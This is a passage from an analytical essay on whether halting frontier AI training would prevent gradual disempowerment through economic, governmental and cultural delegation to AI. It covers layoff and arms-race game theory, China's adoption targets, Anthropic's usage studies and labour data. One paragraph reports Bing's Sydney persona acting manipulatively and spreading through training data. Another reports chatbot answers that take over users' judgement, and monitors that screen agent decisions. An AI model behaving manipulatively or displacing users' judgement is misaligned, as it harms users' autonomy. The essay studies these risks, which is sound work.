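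The treaty wouldn't affect N, the number of competing firms. The cost of AI could fall as programmers found cheaper ways to run old models, or rise if governments restricted chip production. Integration costs would probably fall, because firms would gain experience and suppliers could build software around models that no longer changed every few months. If k dropped from $100,000 to $50,000 without any improvement in AI, each firm would automate all 100 jobs, provided existing AI could do them, while the joint optimum would be 40.

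A halt might also give displaced workers time to retrain. If they recovered 60% of their lost pay instead of 20%, ℓ would halve and the gap would shrink from 36 jobs to 18, but only because the joint optimum would rise to 40. Each firm would automate 58 jobs, slightly more than before, because it would lose fewer customers with each layoff. Retraining would help the workers, but it wouldn't keep people in the jobs where they had some control.

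The exact timing of a cap can matter because, in Banerjee and Wang's model, a region can have a tipping point. If the share of firms with full teams falls below it, the remaining teams disappear too. Suppose AI can replace 55% of a team, residents spend 60% of their income locally, and sales with every team in place are three times the teams' payroll. Suppose also that wages are fixed and the firms' owners live elsewhere. If a firm with a full team keeps 20 cents more of each sales dollar, after AI costs, than an automated firm does, their equations give a tipping point of 24%.

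Then a new model reduces this advantage to 19 cents, and the tipping point rises to 68%. A region where 60% of firms still have full teams would have been recovering before the release. Now its firms automate one by one as they get the chance to reorganise, until no full teams are left, even if AI never improves again. With these numbers, the region is very sensitive to small changes, and the calculation assumes that firms consider only current profits. Still, a cap imposed just after such a release could stop AI from improving without stopping the layoffs.

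### Why a race between states may be easier to stop

People often describe the race to superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma too. In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, argues that it may be a more hopeful game. He imagines two countries, yours and a rival. If yours builds superintelligence alone, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes the order. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction is 10%, and the world order is somewhere between the two.

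If your rival rushes, you have a strong reason to rush too, since winning would mean both a lower risk and a world order you prefer. But if your rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you and a world order led by your country is worth 100. Rushing alone is then worth 50, while mutual restraint is worth 90% of the value you put on the shared order. Restraint is better if you value that order at more than about 56.

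Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each will chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. Each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, so both outcomes are stable. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the same argument using an example in which a country gets 10 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. With those payoffs, a country should hold back whenever it sees a better than one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

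Not every race has payoffs like these, and a great deal depends on what governments believe about the risk. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), racing is the only stable outcome when two states are almost level and neither fears catastrophe enough. Dasdan argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma when getting ahead is beneficial whatever the others do, and he rates it as harder to coordinate than climate change or nuclear weapons. Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless and may not even want a mutual slowdown.

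A government that believes in the extinction risk has a reason for restraint that competing firms lack, because its own country would suffer the full loss. In the layoff model, by contrast, a firm's rivals lose nine tenths of the sales that its layoffs destroy. The race also involves only a few countries, while millions of firms decide how much to delegate.

Checking compliance should be easier too. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres that are hard to hide, and nothing in the ordinary economy would depend on it until it succeeded. AI in general is likely to spread through civilian and military life, so inspectors looking for particular uses would see much that states want to keep secret. The paper concludes that a treaty on all AI development would be infeasible.

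Governments can tax or forbid what firms would never give up voluntarily, but no comparable authority stands above states. For this reason, Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint. But a halt wouldn't provide that regulation. Even if the United States and China trusted each other completely about training and kept their agreement for decades, a firm in either country would still earn an extra $648,000 by automating 56 jobs instead of 20. Either government could tax away that gain at home, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax in only one country could push the automation abroad.

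## What pushes governments and cultural life towards the same delegation?

Governments could restrain competing firms, but they also have their own reasons to delegate to AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe three: rivalry with other states, cheaper administration, and the appeal of AI officials and soldiers that can't refuse an order.

### Rivalry between states

A country that relies on people for its defence, economic planning or regulation may lose ground to one that delegates more of this work to AI. Adopting AI early could matter a great deal in war and diplomacy, so a government may delegate before it knows how well the systems work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) traces this pressure to the absence of any authority above states. A government can't count on others to rescue it, so it tries to keep up with its rivals, and AI that automates labour could become a major source of economic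 strength. In a June working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the United States and China. He thinks only money and physical limits constrain their race.

In *Anarchy as Architect* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), Morgan MacInnes and colleagues argue more generally that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people", a line that Kulveit and colleagues quote. Competition has sometimes helped ordinary people, as when it gave states a reason to build schools. But a technology that made unequal states more competitive could leave people worse off, even if it looked beneficial at first.

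Historical research supports the part of this argument about effectiveness. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that the institutions of territorial states gave them an advantage over other ways of organising power, including a greater capacity to wage war. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, found that over two hundred years countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, and that changes in concentration tended to come before changes in the speed of adoption. Governments also tended to promote new technology when they were worried about growing international competition.

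Neither finding shows that competition made states worse for the people living in them. Railways and electricity spread during those two centuries, and most people gained from them. The argument about harm depends on AI replacing the people a state used to need.

*War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether foreign rivalry drives governments to extract more resources. In its account, leaders also face competition at home, and they try to maximise their resources however strong the competition from abroad. If so, a government at peace with its neighbours would still want cheaper administration and more obedient staff.

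### Cheaper offices and obedient police

Caseworkers in a housing benefit office go home at five, interpret the rules differently and need time to learn a new regulation. An AI system could process applications all night, apply a new regulation almost as soon as the ministry issued it, and treat similar cases more alike. Kulveit and colleagues expect such systems to save money in the long run, even if they are expensive to introduce. Many applicants would be glad of a faster answer. But a caseworker can notice that a rule makes no sense in an unusual case, or warn her superiors that a policy is making people homeless.

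No competitor can put the benefit office out of business, so it probably faces less pressure to delegate to AI than a bank does. That pressure may grow as everyone else adopts AI, because an office staffed only by people could struggle with thousands of AI-written applications and appeals. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) builds on the economists Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which freedom survives only while state and society keep each other in balance. The paper warns that advanced AI could give the state so much power to watch and control people that it dominates them, or could erode the state's legitimacy. A government that refused to use AI would also be taking a risk.

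Obedience is another reason for governments to delegate to AI. Officials build their own power bases, take bribes and sometimes refuse orders on grounds of conscience. AI systems would do none of this if the government could control them. An honest minister fighting corruption might want such a system as much as a dictator would.

Security forces restrain a government because they can refuse its orders, and because they might overthrow it, or let someone else do so, if it badly mistreated the groups they were recruited from. Automating these forces would weaken both restraints. Making AI systems more reliable wouldn't help, since a perfectly obedient system would fire on a crowd even when a soldier might refuse.

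Surveillance can strengthen a government long before machines replace its police. In a commentary for the Prindle Institute, Arnet (2026) writes that Iran used face recognition, internet blackouts and AI to crush protests, and that at least 7,000 people died. Iran had built its surveillance and censorship system over 15 years with technological support from Chinese companies. Face recognition makes protest more dangerous because the police can find people afterwards. But the government still depends on police officers to make the arrests, and they could refuse.

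### When a government needs its citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues think countries without oil could become like rentier states if AI systems produced most of what the state taxes. Their governments could use that income to keep the army and the social elite loyal, as oil-rich governments do.

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and purchases. If a tenth of the population stops working and buying things in protest, the government loses about $8 billion. Now suppose taxes on AI companies bring in $80 billion and taxes on people bring in only $20 billion. The same protest costs the government about $2 billion, so it can more easily wait for the protest to end.

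*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes from the comparison that governments should start taxing AI use early, before they lose their incentive to look after people who no longer work. But it also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is doubtful for the two Gulf monarchies. Their citizens are better described as living fairly comfortably with little say in how they are governed, which is closer to relative disempowerment than to absolute disempowerment.

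Oil income doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one and still taxes its citizens heavily. This suggests that a country with strong institutions could also take in large revenues from AI without becoming unaccountable. But like other oil states, Norway still needs people to staff its ministries and police stations.

### China's adoption targets

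China is the clearest example of a government promoting delegation across a whole society. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued a plan called "AI Plus" covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets a target for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets may be less dramatic than they sound, because the devices include phones, computers and cars, and a household could count towards such a figure without handing over any important decision.

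An official figure from late 2026 needs the same caution. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the national planning agency puts the penetration of AI in key industries above 80%. This figure and China's 70% target measure different things, so it doesn't mean that China has passed the target early. Neither figure measures how much the AI systems decide.

The State Council's plan calls for AI throughout the paperwork of government services, and for officials to plan services before anyone applies for them. It wants more AI in public tenders, in early warning of threats to public security, and in "command and decision-making" during emergencies. It also asks officials to proceed in a safe and orderly way, to assess the risks to employment, and to direct AI towards dangerous work and jobs that employers can't fill. The plan therefore aims to do more than replace people, but a system introduced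 to cover a shortage of clerks could later do the work of the clerks who remain.

Competition is an explicit motive in some plans for particular industries. *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reports that the industry ministry's plan for software companies is meant to reshape their "core competitiveness". By 2028 the ministry wants more than 20,000 major software companies to be using advanced coding tools. China has also set up over 30 national bases where companies can test applications and turn the results into common standards. Xinhua reports that these bases make AI cheaper to adopt. In the layoff model, that would lower the integration cost, which leads each firm to automate more jobs.

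Perry World House's *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* treats government administration as part of the rivalry. It describes China's digital government as very effective and the United States as lacking a clear vision of how AI should change its own bureaucracy. Federalism and Americans' beliefs about what government should be allowed to do make such a vision harder to agree on. Both countries may face similar pressure to delegate, but political institutions can still slow the response.

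### What a halt would change for governments

A halt on training would remove one reason for governments to delegate decisions to AI quickly. A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence might hand over military or economic decisions early, for fear that any delay would be fatal. It would have less to fear if both sides could verify that neither was building it. Milner and Solstad found that governments promoted technology more when they worried about rising competition, which gives this some indirect support. But they explained this mainly by how power is distributed among states, which a halt wouldn't directly change.

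Rivalry could also move from building AI to deploying it. If the United States and China had similar models and could no longer improve them much, the advantage might go to whichever used them more widely in its factories, ministries and armed forces. Both effects are conjecture, because no such treaty has been in force. Still, China's plan already treats wide use as a goal in itself. Most of the plan would remain legal under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which encourages industrial automation. The State Council's call for research on more efficient training would conflict with the draft, and the engineers who do that research now might well move to deployment.

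The other two incentives depend much less on the race. An existing model would save the benefit office just as much money after a halt. A ruler who distrusts his police would still have the same reasons to automate their work, and face recognition doesn't require frontier AI.

A halt could, however, prevent AI from taking over some of that work. If the AI that exists at the time can't run a tax office or a police force without people, governments will still need human staff, and competition between states will still favour those with skilled and cooperative citizens. On MacInnes and colleagues' argument, an early enough halt could preserve a world in which treating people well makes a state stronger, but a halt that came too late would preserve one in which it doesn't.

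### Why people let AI into their private lives

People bring AI into their own lives partly because they like what it offers. Media companies do compete, but culture has no close equivalent of a bank losing customers to a cheaper rival. Few of us can get unlimited patience, affection and understanding from other people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI can supply something like them at any hour, along with tutoring, career advice and therapy. Someone who can't afford a human therapist may turn to AI even if it isn't as good.

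Governments may also encourage this. The State Council wants AI to help with "emotional comfort and companionship" and with the care of children and elderly people. This could improve life for a lonely pensioner, but it also means a state could be promoting AI in the relationships where people form many of their opinions.

Once enough people use AI, those who don't can be at a disadvantage. Suppose most job applicants have an AI system polish their letters and employers use another to choose between them. A letter that an applicant writes herself may never reach a human reader. The same could happen in politics. *Who's in Charge?* mentions that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, and a busy voter might ask a chatbot for a summary instead of listening. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the legal system, where people often can't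 manage without a lawyer.

This pressure could continue after a halt, because each new user gives the remaining people another reason to join, even if AI never improves. A halt would help more with what Kulveit and colleagues call a lack of cultural "antibodies". People took years to learn about spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and they will need time to learn to live with realistic fake videos and charming AI companions. If the technology stopped changing so quickly, schools, parents and courts would have a better chance of catching up.

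AI can also change which ideas survive. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, people could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. A finished model can't learn new patterns like this without further training, so a halt would probably slow the process. The draft treaty would still allow smaller training runs, which could include text written by older models.

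### What people hand over to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, offers some evidence of what people delegate in private. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the other two had helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment. The four analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

To protect users' privacy, AI models did most of the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of three risks in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. When it found a moderate or severe risk, it also checked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

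| Risk | Example of a severe case | Conversations with a severe risk | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Handing over moral judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Handing over personal decisions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

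These shares are small, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day that carried a severe risk of false beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Some users asked the chatbot to write every message they sent to a romantic partner and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending it. A few later felt that the words weren't theirs.

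The numbers are rough. More than 95% of the AI ratings fell within one level of a human rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they would miss a user who regretted a decision a month later and never told Claude. Other chatbots may also have different users and behave differently.

Even perfect measurements would be a poor guide to how far gradual disempowerment has gone, because the study doesn't count delegation as harmful in itself. In its framework, a sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars hasn't lost any power, provided she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. The same is usually true of a programmer who hands over all her coding to AI. Society could therefore delegate a great deal while these rates stayed low.

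The researchers suggest how the individual problem could contribute to the larger one. People working with AI may outcompete people working without it. If AI has also shifted the values expressed in their work, the economy and culture will increasingly reflect those values. The study doesn't test this, but it is plausible that private conversations with AI could influence public life in this way.

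### Better models or growing trust?

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed regret about an action, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they hadn't noticed it was false.

A company that trained its chatbot only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested a system used in Anthropic-style training to score answers on how helpful, honest and harmless they are. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each and used the system to select the best. The share of answers that took over the user's judgement barely changed, so the system did little to encourage or correct this behaviour.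 Under the draft treaty, companies could keep adjusting old models in response to user ratings, as long as each training run stayed below the limit.

Risky conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. People were discussing more personal subjects, but the rates rose within those subjects too. The sharp rise roughly coincided with the release of the Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 models, but the increase continued over several months. Users may have been growing more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings.

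If people hand over more of their judgement because models improve, halting further improvement would remove that cause of the increase. But if they delegate more as they get used to a chatbot and come to trust it, the increase could continue for years with the chatbot they already have. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

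## How far could delegation go if AI systems stopped improving?

If a halt began in December 2026 and no AI system became more capable after that, people could still delegate any work that existing systems can do but that nobody yet uses them for. For gradual disempowerment, the amount of work people delegate matters less than how much they stop deciding for themselves. A doctor who signs whatever treatment the AI suggests has delegated far more than one who has AI type up her notes but still chooses the treatment, even if both use the same software for an hour a day.

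### The gap between capability and use

In March 2026 Anthropic compared what AI could do in each occupation with what people used Claude for. It took the tasks in about 800 occupations from a US database and used an earlier study's ratings of whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task. It then checked which of the feasible tasks appeared often enough in work-related Claude traffic to count. A task counted in full if Claude did it with little human input and half if Claude only helped.

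Suppose a clerk spends 40% of her time on data entry that AI does alone, 40% on letters she writes with AI's help, and 20% on greeting visitors. Her job's coverage is 40% plus half of 40%, or 60%.

The capability rating was 90% in office and administrative work and 94% in computer and mathematical occupations, where Claude covered only 33% of the tasks. Coverage was much higher in a few occupations, reaching 75% for computer programmers and 67% for data entry workers. It was zero for the 30% of workers whose tasks hardly appeared in the traffic, such as cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

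Employers couldn't immediately hand over all the work in the 61-point gap between 94% and 33%, because doubling the speed of a task is a much lower standard than doing it without a person. But the ratings reflect the language models of early 2023, so they miss much of what AI has learned to do since, and the traffic covers only Claude. Some of the gap also has little to do with ability, because legal constraints, software requirements and human checks can hold back the use of a model that is good enough. For example, authorising a repeat prescription got the highest capability rating, but Anthropic hadn't seen Claude do it.

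In a survey launched in April, Anthropic (2026) asked roughly 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could already do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the coverage figures for their occupations. Nearly six in ten expected the share to be larger in a year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. The respondents were regular users, and about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. People with at least 15 years' experience put the current share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgement and knowledge of the situation.

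The best evidence for the workforce as a whole is a nationally representative US survey in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026). They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because workers use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half of workers use it. They also warn that measures based on chat logs tend to sort conversations into generic activities that many occupations share, which may distort figures like Anthropic's.

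The finding that workers in the same occupation differ so much in their use of AI suggests that delegation could keep growing after a halt. If two bookkeepers do nearly the same work and only one of them uses AI, the other probably isn't waiting for a better model. She may distrust it, or her employer may not have paid for it, and either could change even if models stopped improving.

If Claude's coverage of all computer and mathematical occupations reached the level for programmers, it would rise from 33% to 75% without any improvement in AI. This rough estimate is probably too high, since programming suits language models unusually well, but even half of that rise would be a large change. A halt would leave nearly all of the work of cooks and mechanics with people.

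### A company where agents do most of the hours

Anthropic is an example of how far delegation can go when a company reorganises around AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that software engineers' output of code changes grew fivefold in six months.

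People still direct the agents. Agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for instructions or answers. Managing agents grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. Staff also spend more time in meetings than they did a year earlier, perhaps because more of their work is now coordinating and deciding what to do.

But they can't look at everything the agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) highlights one of the study's figures. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 424 hours to read what agents in engineering and research write in a week, far more than the 168 hours a week contains.

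Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The measure has an obvious weakness, because Claude investigated how the company did each task and a separate Claude model then rated it.

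IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, says that agents made more than a billion decisions in August and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those went to a person. Employees at Anthropic still choose what the company works on, but software checks nearly all of the steps, so somebody can be in charge of a project without knowing how most of it was done.

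In 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was new, most of the staff Anthropic surveyed thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Employees now take on harder problems as soon as a new model arrives, which suggests that better models caused much of the increase in delegation. A halt in early 2026 would therefore probably have slowed it. But Anthropic is a poor guide to other employers. It already uses AI for almost everything AI can do, so it needs a better model to delegate much more, whereas most employers could do so with existing models.

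### What has happened to jobs so far?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. This gap had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

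SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain. Those falls began in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so AI can hardly explain the earliest part. Higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom in technology may explain some of the rest.

Unemployment figures show even less. Anthropic's March study compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with workers who had no exposure, and found no clear difference in how their unemployment had changed since ChatGPT appeared. The method could have missed an effect smaller than about one percentage point. Young people had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant. Some may have stayed in their existing jobs or gone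 back to school instead. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic economist Peter McCrory still saw no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers in a later update.

Interviews help explain how hiring can fall without a rise in unemployment. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating a position that someone held, according to Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*. About a third of the reductions came from leaving posts empty after people resigned. One company gave an agent the work of checking documents against its approval rules and cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Neely points out that Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, so the results can suggest a trend but can't establish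 how common it is across all companies.

If this is how most firms reduce their staff, much of the effect of existing AI may still be to come. Suppose a department of 100 people loses a tenth of its staff each year to resignation and retirement and replaces nobody. After five years, 59 people are left. The AI has to be able to do the work of those who left, but it doesn't have to improve during those five years, and the firm never has to announce a layoff.

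### Why job figures don't measure influence

None of these studies measures how much people still decide. A loan officer who used to judge each application might now approve whatever a model recommends. Her employer still pays her, so payroll records don't change. If she gets through three times as many applications, her productivity goes up, which a statistician could reasonably count as good news. By contrast, when a warehouse replaces its packers with robots, the jobs disappear and the packers lose the power to strike, but the managers make the same decisions as before.

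Labour's share of national income is a better measure because it roughly shows how much the economy still depends on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues used its long stability as evidence for implicit alignment. But the share can also fall because oil prices boom or large firms gain market power. And it counts the loan officer's salary the same way whether she makes the decisions or only approves them.

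Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring control over decisions. Researchers could estimate the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. In culture, they could track how much popular material comes from AI. In politics, they could track AI's role in writing policy and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Much of this data would be hard to collect. If a director signs an AI system's proposal, the company will record the decision as hers, and she may not know how often she would have chosen differently without it.

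Anthropic's June report rates how much each conversation leaves to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Building a website scores higher than translating a document, because the original text largely determines the translation. But the scale doesn't account for how important the choices are, so a model that picks the colours and layout of a bakery's website could score higher than one that applies a bank's rules and refuses somebody a mortgage.

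### What would keep improving under a cap?

So far we have assumed that a halt freezes AI completely. A training cap alone wouldn't, because researchers could still find ways to get more from the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit five years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained today with 243 (3⁵) times as much computation.

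The table applies this to the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that a ban on research cuts the yearly gain to 1.5 times.

| Years after the halt | Equivalent run today, if efficiency triples each year | Equivalent run today, if efficiency grows 1.5 times each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
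| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025. With a threefold yearly gain, a run at the ceiling would pass that amount after a little more than four years, but with the slower gain it would take more than ten.

Monitoring would also become harder. The draft would leave training runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight. After five years of threefold annual gains, such a run would be worth 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, more than half of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. To keep the same control over what people could train, inspectors would have to lower the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 H100 chips to about a fifteenth of one chip. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

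This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. Progress can also come in jumps, which give governments less warning than a steady threefold gain each year. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to almost two years of average progress.

The threefold figure may be too high for a world with a treaty, because it comes from years when AI research was growing fast and researchers had ever larger clusters for their experiments. Even without a ban on research, a training cap would rule out the largest experiments, and some methods may help only in runs larger than the cap allows.

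For the first few years, though, delegation would depend less on new models than on what people built around the old ones. In Anthropic's June report, people left more to Claude's judgement in Claude Code, a tool in which the model can edit files and run programs, than in the company's chat and office products. The difference was 0.37 points on the five-point scale, and still 0.26 points among conversations that used the Sonnet models, so better models explain only part of it. The median Claude Code session needed a single human prompt to produce a blog post or an article, while the median conversation in the chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. People who choose Claude Code may be more willing to delegate, but the result fits the idea that better software can increase delegation without a better model.

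Developers could also specialise old models using an organisation's own records, as the bank in the earlier example did with its loan files. A hospital group or an insurer could do the same.

Cheaper computation can also partly make up for a model's lack of ability. Suppose a model gets one insurance claim in ten wrong, too many for an insurer to trust it alone. If a second copy checks the work and catches nine errors in ten, the error rate falls to one in a hundred. In practice the gain would be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Still, an insurer could afford several checks on every claim if the price of running the model fell far enough. The draft's restrictions on research into more efficient inference and its possible limits on chip production would work against such a fall in price.

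### How fast would people hand over the rest?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. They argue that building products with a new ability and reorganising institutions around those products takes longer than inventing the ability. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they think supervising AI will be a growing part of people's jobs.

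The survey by Bick and colleagues supports them, since a technology that most workers in most occupations don't use can't have transformed those occupations yet. The interviews in *Working with AI* also support them, because companies said the most valuable uses often required reorganising people's roles. A halt wouldn't remove the need for that work.

By contrast, Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken argued in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that existing training methods could automate most office work within about five years, even if nobody invented better ones, as long as companies collected enough data on each job. They thought collecting the data would be worthwhile because the salaries at stake are so large.

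This claim is about methods, not finished models. Somebody would still have to train models for work such as accounting and insurance claims. A complete freeze would prevent that training, but the draft treaty would allow much of it because its limits on each training run leave room for specialisation. On this view, a halt like the treaty's could leave most office work open to automation.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division between people who build AI and people who don't. Over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of at least 80% of their current work. The staff have early access to models and a stake in their success, and they do the kind of work AI is best at. But the two groups also differed in their experience of the tools they already had. On tasks that suit AI, 59% of the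 staff said it cut the time by at least three quarters, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Part of that difference may come from skill in using AI, which other workers could acquire during a halt.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals, courts and most government offices, where jobs can't change until someone changes the rules. They seem less right about software, where Claude went in six months from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it. Much office work lies in between. An insurer can stop replacing clerks who retire without a new law, but it needs a few years to rebuild its procedures.

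Slow adoption could make a halt less effective. Suppose existing AI could take over 60 of every 100 tasks in an industry, and firms have handed over 20 so far. If they hand over four more each year, they will take ten years to reach the limit of what existing AI can do, so a five-year treaty would expire without having prevented any delegation. If they hand over 20 a year, they will reach the limit in two years, and the treaty would keep them there for its remaining three years.

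## Could a cap on capability be enough by itself?

If AI never improved again, firms would eventually hand over all the work it can do, but no more. A supporter of a halt could argue that this is enough protection. Gradual disempowerment depends on machines that outcompete people in almost every function, so a cap set below that level would leave people with work, income and some influence over their governments. Governments would not need special rules for particular jobs, such as loan officers or police.

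### Would the economy still need people?

Suppose a surveying firm has AI write its reports, but only people can inspect the houses. If the firm can write ten times as many reports, inspections limit its output, so its surveyors can ask for more money. Economists would call AI and surveyors complements. If AI could judge a house from photographs, the two would be substitutes, and cheaper AI would give the firm a reason to employ fewer surveyors.

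The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily firms switch between two inputs when their prices change. It is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, build their model of automation on a standard formula that contains this number. In the simplest version there are only two inputs, AI work and human work, and each earns half of all income at first. If AI work then grows g times while human work stays the same, labour's share of income becomes

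1 / (1 + g^((σ − 1)/σ))

For a tenfold increase and σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and labour's share is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. For σ = 2, the exponent is ½ and the share is 1/(1 + √10), or about 24%.

| | Before | AI work grows tenfold, complements (σ = 0.5) | AI work grows tenfold, substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 182 | 433 |
| Paid to workers | 50 | 165 | 104 |
| Paid to owners of AI | 50 | 17 | 329 |

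Workers earn more in both cases, but their share of income falls by half when AI substitutes for them. That share matters at least as much as their pay for gradual disempowerment, because a shop or a government that gets three quarters of its money from the owners of AI has less reason to respond to what everyone else wants.

A halt wouldn't stop AI work from growing, since owners could run more copies of the models they have. But it could leave some tasks that AI couldn't do, so that AI as a whole still complemented human labor. Adding more AI would then make human labor relatively scarcer and raise wages.

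Korinek and Suh also show how this could go wrong. Production in their model needs many tasks of different complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. As that level rises, workers gain because machines do more of the work around them, but workers also crowd into fewer tasks. In one example, machines are ten times as plentiful as workers and the tasks are strong complements (σ = 0.2). Wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of the tasks, and then fall by about 85%. The figures below follow from the model's formula.

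| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage (1 = no automation) | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
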